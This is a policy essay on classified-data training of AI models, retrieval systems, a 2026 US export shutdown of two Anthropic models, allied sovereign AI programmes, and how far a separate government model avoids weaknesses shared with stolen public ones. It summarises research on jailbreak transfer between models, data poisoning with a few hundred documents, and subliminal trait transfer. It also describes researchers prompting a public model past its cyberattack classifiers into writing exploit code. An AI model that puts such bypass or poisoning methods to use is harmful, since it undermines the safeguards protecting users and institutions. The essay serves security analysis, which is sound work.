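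According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. If that went well, it would put a copy of a company's model in a data centre approved for classified work and train the copy on secret data there. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

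Each step deals with a different problem. The trial on ordinary images would show whether further training improves the model enough to justify exposing secret images to it. The secure site keeps the data away from the company's other computers. Training a copy leaves the public model unchanged, so nothing secret can leak through the public chatbot. However, owning the data does not settle who owns the trained weights, and neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports who would own them.

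The plan would create a new risk inside the government. Intelligence agencies give people access to secrets according to their need to know. In an ordinary archive, software can check a reader's clearance before it opens a document. Training blends the documents into billions of shared weights, so the model has no separate files to lock. A user who phrases a question the right way may get back part of a document they could not have opened.

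Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem with the Pentagon's plan. As Engadget summarised his point, a military-only model would not reveal secrets to the public, but staff could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used the same model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) includes an example from the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond, in which an Iraq specialist asks for the real names of American agents in an Asian country. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem a "Catch-22" because a model that has learned enough to do its job has also learned too much.

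The military copy would be harder to reach than the public model, but its theft would be much more serious, because the thief could question it for secrets as well as study its behaviour.

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies relevant documents with each question. In the secure version German describes, the agency first converts its files into a searchable library, and each analyst can search only the parts that match their clearance. When an analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds the relevant reports and passes them to a commercial model on secure servers, which writes an answer from them. The system can then erase the exchange, so the model retains nothing. An Iraq analyst who asks about agents in China gets no answer, because the parts of the library open to that analyst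 contain no such reports.

Much of this account comes from people who sell such systems. Raymond runs Unstructured, which prepares files for them, and Nicolas Chaillan, who estimates the market at $2 billion, founded the Pentagon supplier Ask Sage. Their description of need-to-know is still sound. A government can also use retrieval with any supplier's model, so it loses little when it switches suppliers.

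Retrieval works best when the answer is a fact in a document. It works less well for teaching a model a skill, such as recognising a camouflaged missile launcher in a radar image. An expert learns that from thousands of examples, which a model cannot reread for every question. The case for training is strongest for this kind of skill, which the Pentagon's proposed trial on satellite images would test. A cautious agency might train a model on images and other examples that every user is cleared to see, and keep the names of agents in a database with access controls. It could also train a separate model for each group of secrets, but it would then pay for training many times and lose the ability to connect information across groups.

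Each time the company releases a better base model, the Pentagon would have to repeat its secure further training or accept a model trained on its secrets that reasoned less well than the public one. This weakens the claim that adaptation gives a government both the latest commercial model and its own special knowledge.

There appears to be no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun. Officials' announcements since March have been about running models on secret networks. A Pentagon official told German in April that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but gave no timetable. In September Mazol said that the department would extend frontier models from its unclassified network to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which are secret projects with tighter rules about who may take part. The agreements on 1 May also covered deployment. Training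 could be going on in secret, particularly since much of the contracts is blacked out.

### Whether the Pentagon was developing its own models

Headlines in March 2026 gave the impression that the Pentagon was developing its own language models to replace Claude. Stanley's wording caused part of the confusion. eWeek reported that, after his remark about bringing several models into government-owned environments, he added that "engineering work has begun on these LLMs". Readers could take this to mean that government engineers were building models.

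The details suggest that the government was adapting existing models rather than training its own. Stanley expected the models to be ready for operational use "very soon", which would be unlikely if the government had just begun training a frontier model. Bloomberg reported in the same article that the effort was to "install a different large-language model". The work Stanley described fits the process that the former defence official outlined for GenAI.mil, in which engineers work on the environment around the model.

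Later events support this reading. Within six months the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. Mazol presented the move away from the department's own "homebrew" models as progress. The August and September announcements don't mention any frontier model that the Pentagon trained itself.

### Asking companies to build custom models for science

The Energy Department asked for ideas on AI partnerships under its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI and the data of the national laboratories. In *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommended that the department go beyond installing finished products and develop custom models in stages. It would work with commercial frontier companies or with focused research organisations, which concentrate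 on a particular scientific problem. The think tank argued that today's general models reason well but have not learned enough from specialised material such as DNA sequences, protein structures and experimental results.

The foundation proposed that the department use several models instead of putting all of this material into one large model. A general-purpose model would send questions to smaller scientific models through an API, a standard way for one program to use another. If a researcher asked for a heat-resistant alloy, for example, the general model would pass candidate mixtures to a model trained on materials data, read the predictions and suggest what to test in the laboratory.

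Keeping the general model separate from the scientific models has practical advantages. The department could replace the general model when a better one appeared without retraining its scientific models, and scientists could improve their own models at their own pace. Many scientific models also have internal designs suited to one kind of data, which are hard to merge with a language model. The foundation warned that training everything together could make the general model worse at what it already does and would use a lot of computing power with an uncertain result. It made an exception for fields such as advanced mathematics, where reasoning is the main ability required. It also suggested that the department review the approach after a year, which would be important because the foundation gave no experimental comparison of the two designs.

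Under this design, a government worried about dependence would own and control the scientific data, and perhaps the specialised models, because it has something unusual to contribute there. It would rent general reasoning from whichever company was ahead. The separation from commercial products would be weakest in the general model, which users would interact with directly and which could be the same one the company sells to the public. For classified research, the department would have to run the general model inside a secure site, because the questions alone could reveal what its scientists were working on.

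The custom models would not necessarily be exclusive to the government either. The foundation wanted contracts that protect a company's existing technology and let it keep the commercial benefits of taking part. It also favoured selling foreign customers controlled access to models trained on Energy Department data. Those terms would attract companies that can earn far more from the public than from one department, but the government would have to share the models with other customers.

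## The case for sovereign models in allied countries

The Foundation for American Innovation imagined foreign governments as customers with controlled access to American models. Many US allies are spending money to avoid depending on access that another country controls. This is usually called sovereign AI, a term for any attempt by a state to control the models, computers or data behind the AI it relies on.

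Theft of weights plays a small part in the allies' reasoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the motives for sovereign AI under national interest, soft power and technological sovereignty, which includes control over sensitive data and freedom from foreign technology. Allied governments get most of their frontier models from American companies, which must obey US government orders. In February 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that many countries were hedging against new American restrictions and feared that Washington would use their dependence as leverage. Four months later the United States cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models in the world.

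### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The government received a report from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws despite the classifiers. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

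On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or "in-country" transfer (a change of user or use within one foreign country) of either model. The rule applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in America, because US regulations can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil as an export.

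Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's older models kept working.

The department based the letter on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to restrict every foreigner in the world. In the letter, the department also treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give it this power. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn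 the order.

Earlier American policy had at least distinguished between friends and adversaries. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, recall that the Biden administration's export framework of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but given 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025 without replacing it, so the June letter had no list of allies to exempt.

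Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether there had been a serious danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce Fable's demonstration of the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. Tech Policy Press, citing a single source, reports that officials may also have acted because they worried that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. If so, the US government cut off its allies partly because it feared copying.

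On 26 June a second letter from the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at one of those organisations could therefore use Mythos, even though the French government could not.

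The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July.

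Mythos did not return on the same terms, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to a wider group, including foreign partners. Later in July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Mythos and a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The government had still not published its rules in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

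The shutdown itself probably did little damage. The public had had Fable for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to an older Claude model. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but three days is a short time for a hospital to build anything important on a new model. The allies were alarmed by how easily it happened. One letter had removed the best available models overnight, without notice or published criteria, and its terms were the same for Britain and France as for China.

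### How the allies reacted

European officials had talked for years about an American "kill switch" for technology they relied on. In the week after the order, G7 leaders meeting in Évian discussed one that Washington had just used. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

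Macron explored ways for foreign users to reach the models through trusted partners and raised the options with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The European Commission also wanted both an exemption and independence. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe", and called the episode proof that the EU needed more control over its own technology. The order came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

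*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported reactions from other countries. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the issue to war, because the most capable models are now used in drones, drone defences, and cyber security. *Dependence Day* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the order as a step towards making it normal for states to cut foreigners off from digital services.

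Some of these people were already arguing for the policies that the episode seemed to support. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used it to criticise Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building capable models. The European Commission had published a technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. About 90% of public cloud contracts would remain open to suppliers from anywhere. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

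### What the sovereign programmes are building

CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It includes projects with explicit national strategic aims and substantial public investment in domestic computers, models or data. The index began in April 2026 with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By the August update, which used data up to June, it had 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU.

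Investment in sovereign AI is much more concentrated than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes about 90% of disclosed investment to the ten largest spenders, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Outside the top group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures mix announced plans with money already spent, so they overstate what governments have built. They also omit secret government spending, which would include most military projects.

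More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one foreign partner, and about half of all the projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer.

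Sovereign AI projects have become somewhat more independent since January. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% in the latest update. CNAS also counted 21 projects that train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) attributes this growth to governments' fear that foreign providers may cut them off. All of the resulting models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

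A weaker model can still be useful for a narrow task such as translation. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned version did better than Meta's Llama Scout. A canton that runs the model itself also doesn't have to send its documents to a foreign company. Apertus would be a poor choice for finding flaws in an operating system, but Ticino only needed it for translation.

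South Korea has a larger project. Its science ministry funds the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, in which a consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1. Pretraining took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which SK Telecom bought itself, and used about ten trillion tokens of data, including Korean documents and books. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time, which reduces the computing needed to run it. The consortium released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. South Korea has not disclosed the total budget. The project's engineers say they aim to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models, though they trained A.X K1 entirely on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

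Britain has spent mainly on computers and companies. Chatham House traces its interest in sovereign AI partly to the 2025 defence review, which treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of weapons. Woodward and Rogoyski list the main commitments:

- £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030
- a £500 million investment phase for the Sovereign AI Unit, which opened in April 2026 to back British firms
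- a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a £750 million national supercomputer, due in 2030

A group of British firms is also building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Google DeepMind began in London, but its American parent company, Alphabet, controls its models.

The EU's largest programme supports new data centres rather than commissioning a model. In July the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's shared supercomputing body, invited companies to bid to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. The Joint Undertaking and several member states will buy computing time from the winners, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The programme aims for more than €30 billion of investment, but only about €1 billion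 was committed at the launch, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

Companies will have to find most of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories. Each site will need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece that describes the public share as guaranteed demand for private operators. In one of the two groups of projects, each site can get up to €200 million of EU money in its first phase and up to €800 million more in its second (ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). The chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get the hardware they need, according to its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The bidding is also running late. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders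 for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) was originally due to close on 12 November but now has deadlines of 3 December and 4 February 2027.

The United Arab Emirates has spent the most, reportedly putting about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. In return for an agreement with the United States for a huge data centre campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Japan, the other big spender, is more selective. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its aim as developing domestic models and computers for particular uses, as a fallback, while staying integrated in global supply chains.

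| Programme | Who does the work | What it produces | Computers | Who can get the weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Apertus | Two federal universities | A model trained from scratch | National supercomputer | Anyone | Ticino has adapted it for confidential translation |
| South Korea, A.X K1 | Consortium led by SK Telecom | A model trained from scratch | Nvidia chips that SK Telecom bought | Anyone | Weights released |
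| United Kingdom, national model | Group of British firms | An open-weight model | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer | Anyone, once released | Release planned for late 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates, Falcon | Emirati developers with state backing | A family of open-weight models | American chips, under US export conditions | Anyone | Large campus planned with the US |
| EU gigafactories | Companies and public bodies that win the bidding | Computing time, not a model | Mostly American chips | Does not apply | Second bidding deadline in February 2027 |

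None of the four model programmes in the table reserves its weights for government. This makes sense as protection against losing access to foreign models, but would be a strange choice for a state mainly worried about theft. According to CNAS, most countries see sovereignty over models as being able to run, modify and govern a model at home, and care less about having exclusive access to it.

Some governments do want something closer to a military model. CNAS mentions a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian platform for defence data.

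### Controlling where a model runs and controlling how it is trained

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state can have sovereignty over running AI models without having sovereignty over training them. A state has sovereignty over running a model if it keeps a copy on computers it controls, so that no foreign government or company can switch it off. Sovereignty over training requires the ability to produce new models that keep pace with the best. They think almost any reasonably prosperous state can afford sovereignty over running models, but that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to sovereignty over training.

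The computers needed to run models for government and critical infrastructure are estimated to cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and employing staff who can test and operate the models costs tens of millions a year. Training a frontier model costs billions, and that cost keeps growing.

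Money is only one of the obstacles. Power and cooling for a large site can take years to arrange. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Few countries have enough experienced researchers, and the leading laboratories have practical knowledge that outsiders cannot easily buy. Falling costs help a state that wants a fixed level of ability, because each year it can train last year's model for less, but the leading laboratories will have moved ahead by then.

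They therefore advise governments to prepare for the next shutdown. A government should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. It should store the weights itself, since a foreign government could also block a download site. It also needs enough computers to run the model. Moonshot, for example, recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to serve Kimi K3. Finally, the government should rehearse switching models. An order like the one in June would then leave it with worse AI for a while instead of none.

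The United States gives its own agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Unlike its allies, however, the United States can give orders to most of the suppliers.

This strategy's weak point is its dependence on others to keep publishing good open-weight models. Chinese companies now lead in releasing them, and Beijing could hold back future ones. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it imposed them, Washington might control both allied governments' main supplier and, through pressure on allied companies, part of their reserve. A stored copy would still work in any of these cases, but it would go out of date.

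Woodward and Rogoyski think that a model behind the frontier can do a lot of defensive security work, such as sorting through computer logs, checking code and deciding which flaws to fix first, but offers much less reassurance against an attacker with a better model. They call a lagging national capability "a floor, not parity". To make up the difference, they say allies should negotiate standing guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies if the supplier country breaks its word.

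This is the least convincing part of their argument, because they also write that such assurances are never fully credible. Europe's claim to be a trusted partner did not get it an exemption in June, and a future administration could ignore a promise made by this one. A treaty might make another sudden shutdown more politically damaging, but it would probably not stop a president who believed a model was dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. Washington's later control over partner lists gives this some support.

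Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questions whether allies need frontier models. She told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth a race, and she suggested smaller, more efficient models. Her suggestion is sensible for translation or office work but less persuasive for cyber security, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

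### Pooling, and the precedent of Galileo

The best reply to Woodward and Rogoyski is that they mostly assess countries one at a time. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool its computing power with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Together these countries have far more money and researchers than any one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski also favour pooling computers for running models, and some of their doubts about a country acting alone do not apply to a group this large.

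Europe has built its own alternative to an American system before. For years the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries had been allied with Washington for decades, but they still paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, and together the three cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski use this history to warn Washington that the mere possibility of a cut-off leads allies to build duplicates. Galileo also shows that a group of allies can finish such a duplicate when they care enough.

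The comparison has limits because a navigation satellite does much the same job every year, so a second system has caught up once it is as accurate as the first. A European model would need regular successors to keep pace, and each would cost more than the last.

Galileo is also useful alongside GPS, because a receiver can use signals from several systems and still give a position if one disappears. An allied model could likewise serve as a backup if it were good enough to take over essential work, even if everyone normally preferred the American one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar case at the G7, where he wanted democracies to produce "also the second most capable AI" as well as the first. Aiming for a strong second place would cost a group much less than trying to lead, although it would have to keep spending.

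Dependence on imported chips is a more awkward difference between sovereign models and satellites. A satellite system that relied on American parts for every replacement would have given Europe less independence, and so does a data centre full of Nvidia processors. Chips already delivered will keep working whatever Washington decides, which makes them safer than a subscription to an American model. But a model developer needs new chips regularly, and American export controls could stop the next delivery.

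Scale is also a problem. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier version of the gigafactory plan, with four or five sites of about 100,000 AI chips each, or about 500,000 at most. SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 at a single site, Colossus 2, and plans to reach a million. European industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much as American. The EU could still train a respectable model with a fraction of the gigafactories' chips, but it would have to reserve them for that purpose. The current plan spreads the chips among competing operators, who will sell computing time to many customers. A closer equivalent of Galileo would be a joint decision to train one model, with a public owner and a budget for its successors.

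Washington could reduce the pressure for such a project. CNAS recommends that it make access to American AI more predictable and accept that even close allies will not depend on it completely. A published rule with exemptions for allies would have spared them most of the trouble in June. The history of GPS suggests that these steps would not satisfy every ally, because European governments went on to pay for Galileo even after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal.

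## Does a separate model protect against theft of the public one?

Publishing a model's weights, as most of the allied programmes do, does not help a government that fears theft. Training a separate model and keeping it secret probably denies adversaries much of what they could learn from stealing the public one, but separately trained models still share some weaknesses. The government also has to guard the separate model, and if it does that badly, it can end up more exposed than it was with a shared commercial model.

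### From a base model to its descendants

A thief can test a stolen model in private and without limit, and can also watch the numbers inside it change as it processes a message, which a customer of the online service cannot do. This helps the thief attack the government's system only if that system shares the stolen model's weaknesses.

Most research on this question uses jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on an openly available base model worked significantly better against models fine-tuned from that base than jailbreaks developed on unrelated bases did. The attacker in the study could not query the fine-tuned models at all, which is roughly the position of a spy whose target is on a classified network.

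Thorough retraining may remove some of these weaknesses. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that accept images as well as text, and found that images that broke a base model often failed after developers fine-tuned the whole model. But some weaknesses persisted, and an attacker with only the base model could find them. An adapted model should therefore be safer the more its makers have changed it, but neither study shows how much further training a government would need.

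Different models from the same company also tend to fail in similar ways. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public contest to attack AI agents, found similar patterns of vulnerability between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Outsiders don't know how much training each pair shared, so the result can't separate the effect of inherited weights from that of the company's data and methods. Either way, a government that pays a company to pretrain a second model should expect it to share some of the public model's weaknesses.

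### Between separately trained models

The best evidence on whether jailbreaks carry over between separate models comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), which compared 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. For each pair, the study measured how much the two models overlapped in which harmless requests they represented as similar, a rough sign of whether they represent language in the same way. The more alike two models were, the more reliably a strong jailbreak against one also worked against the other. No pair of very similar models had low carry-over.

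Some dissimilar pairs had high carry-over too, so training an unrelated model lowers the risk but does not guarantee protection. Lineage is an imperfect guide to similarity. *AnchorRep* (2025), a paper on defending models against this kind of attack, found that Microsoft's Phi-2 closely resembles the Llama family internally although it does not descend from Llama, while Google's Gemma barely resembles Phi-2. A government would have to measure how similar its model is to the public ones, because it could not infer this from the developer's name.

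Whether an attack developed on the stolen model works on a separate one also depends on the type of attack. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), text jailbreaks can work on several separately trained models, but attacks that act directly on a model's internal representations do not transfer. Images designed to jailbreak one model also generally fail on others. A separate model could therefore make access to the public model's internals much less useful to a thief, but the government would still be exposed to text jailbreaks. This matters because most people use office assistants through text.

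A separate model may also give a government less protection if it is less robust than the best commercial ones. In the contest with the Claude and GPT models, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones. An adversary who learns to beat the commercial models may therefore beat a less robust government model too, however different its lineage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later contest, warns that such results may overstate how well attacks transfer, because contestants who saw a tactic work on one model could adapt it for the next.

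Models from rival companies also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which errors grew more alike as the models became more capable. Forecasting mistakes are not security flaws, but the trend is a problem for a government that wants a model as capable as the frontier without the same weaknesses.

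*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that researchers can reach very different conclusions about how alike models are, depending on which models they include and what they count as independence. Two competent teams could therefore apply these measurements to the same government model and disagree about how separate it is.

### What a separate model may still share

Training data is the most obvious ingredient the two models would share. Grogan points out that developers pretrain mainly on web pages, digitised books and published code, which any team can collect. A government can add secret records, but it would still need a huge amount of general text to teach a model language, programming and common knowledge.

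An adversary could compromise both a government model and a public one without stealing either, by poisoning training data that they share. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves in circumstances the attacker has chosen. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Frontier models are far larger, so it is uncertain whether the number holds for them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a possible route for such material, since many ordinary websites publish contributions from outsiders and developers later collect those pages. A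 government that screened its data more strictly would lower this risk but have less data to train on.

A government developer trying to catch up would also be tempted to distill a stronger model, because training on that model's answers is a cheap way to acquire its skills. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made the two more alike and made jailbreaks carry over between them more often.

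The effect also shows up across groups of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks it took to defeat every model in a pool. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. For a pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

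Testing one model at a time can miss most of this change. In a pool of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5%. A government could train its model on commercial output, get an acceptable score on its own security tests, and not notice that the model had become vulnerable to the same attacks as everyone else's.

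Screening the generated text might not help, because traits can pass through seemingly unrelated material. Researchers have tested this by giving a "teacher" model a strong liking for an animal, having it write lists of numbers, and training a "student" model on those numbers. The student often acquires the same liking. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student began as the same model, typically raising the student's preference by 35 percentage points. The effect was much weaker when the two came from different model families, occurring in 14% of runs and typically adding 2.5 points. The experiments used very small models and harmless preferences, so it is unknown whether security flaws would spread this way in a frontier model.

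Adversaries already have models trained partly on the outputs of the public ones. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models. These imitations reveal less about the originals than stolen weights would, but their owners can study them in private. A government model related to the public ones is therefore somewhat exposed even if nobody steals any weights.

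Models trained separately can still share weaknesses if they rely on the same software or equipment. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed one model file with a known security flaw and found it in 24 fine-tuned descendants, in 82 applications on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in the published packages of a software project that used it. The flaw was in how programs load the file, so a government using the same tools could have the same kind of problem with its own weights. Writing its own tools might not avoid shared flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to one specification, and many of the programs failed in the same places.

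The government and the companies would probably also buy the same chips, and a flaw in a chip's built-in software would affect both. Someone who moves from a company to the government project brings useful knowledge of how the public model works, but may also bring the company's habits and mistakes. If a foreign intelligence service had already recruited that person, it would gain a source inside the project.

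### How much separation each arrangement buys

If the government uses a shared commercial model, anyone who steals that model has the same one the government uses. Using several companies' models side by side helps a little, but the results for pools of models show that an attacker may need far fewer attacks than there are models.

An adapted model gives some separation from its base, in proportion to how much the further training changes it. The choice of base matters even more, because an adversary has to steal a closed model but can download an open-weight one. The national laboratories' exposure therefore depends as much on their choice of base models as on the security of their buildings.

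A government-exclusive model is no more separate from the public model than one adapted from it, unless the company pretrains it separately. Even then, the company would probably reuse its data, methods and staff. The contract would have to require separate pretraining and let someone verify it. It should also restrict training on text generated by the public model, because that would make the two models more alike.

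A government-built model offers the most separation from the public one, provided that its makers control what goes into it and never publish the weights. Even then, it would probably learn from much the same web pages as commercial models. Its main advantage over a separately pretrained company model is that the government can check and enforce these conditions itself.

### A worked example

A government has to weigh the benefit of a separate model against the risk that its own model is stolen. The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. Let *a* be the chance that someone steals the public model in a given year, *t* the chance that the theft materially helps them against the government's system, and *g* the chance that someone steals the government's own model that year.

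The government escapes harm from the public theft with probability 1 − a·t, and keeps its own copy safe with probability 1 − g. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that both hold is the product of the two. The yearly exposure, meaning the chance that at least one goes wrong, is therefore:

1 − (1 − a·t)(1 − g)

Suppose the public model has a 20% chance of being stolen in a given year. For a government model related to it, let t, the chance that this theft also harms the government, be 0.7, and let g, the chance that the government's own model is stolen, be 0.03. The chance of at least one harmful theft that year is then 1 − 0.86 × 0.97, or 16.6%. For a separate model, let t fall to 0.1 but g rise to 0.08, assuming that a new government project guards its weights less well. The chance is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or 9.8%. Over five years at the same odds, it would be about 60% with the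 related model and 40% with the separate one.

The separate model no longer reduces exposure once its own g reaches about 14.9%, because 0.98 × (1 − g) then equals 0.834 and exposure is back to 16.6%. In this example, the government could be almost five times as likely to lose its separate model as its copy of the related one and still have the same exposure.

The result changes quickly with the other inputs:

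| Assumption | Exposure, related model | Exposure, separate model | Separate model pays if its g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 16.6% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
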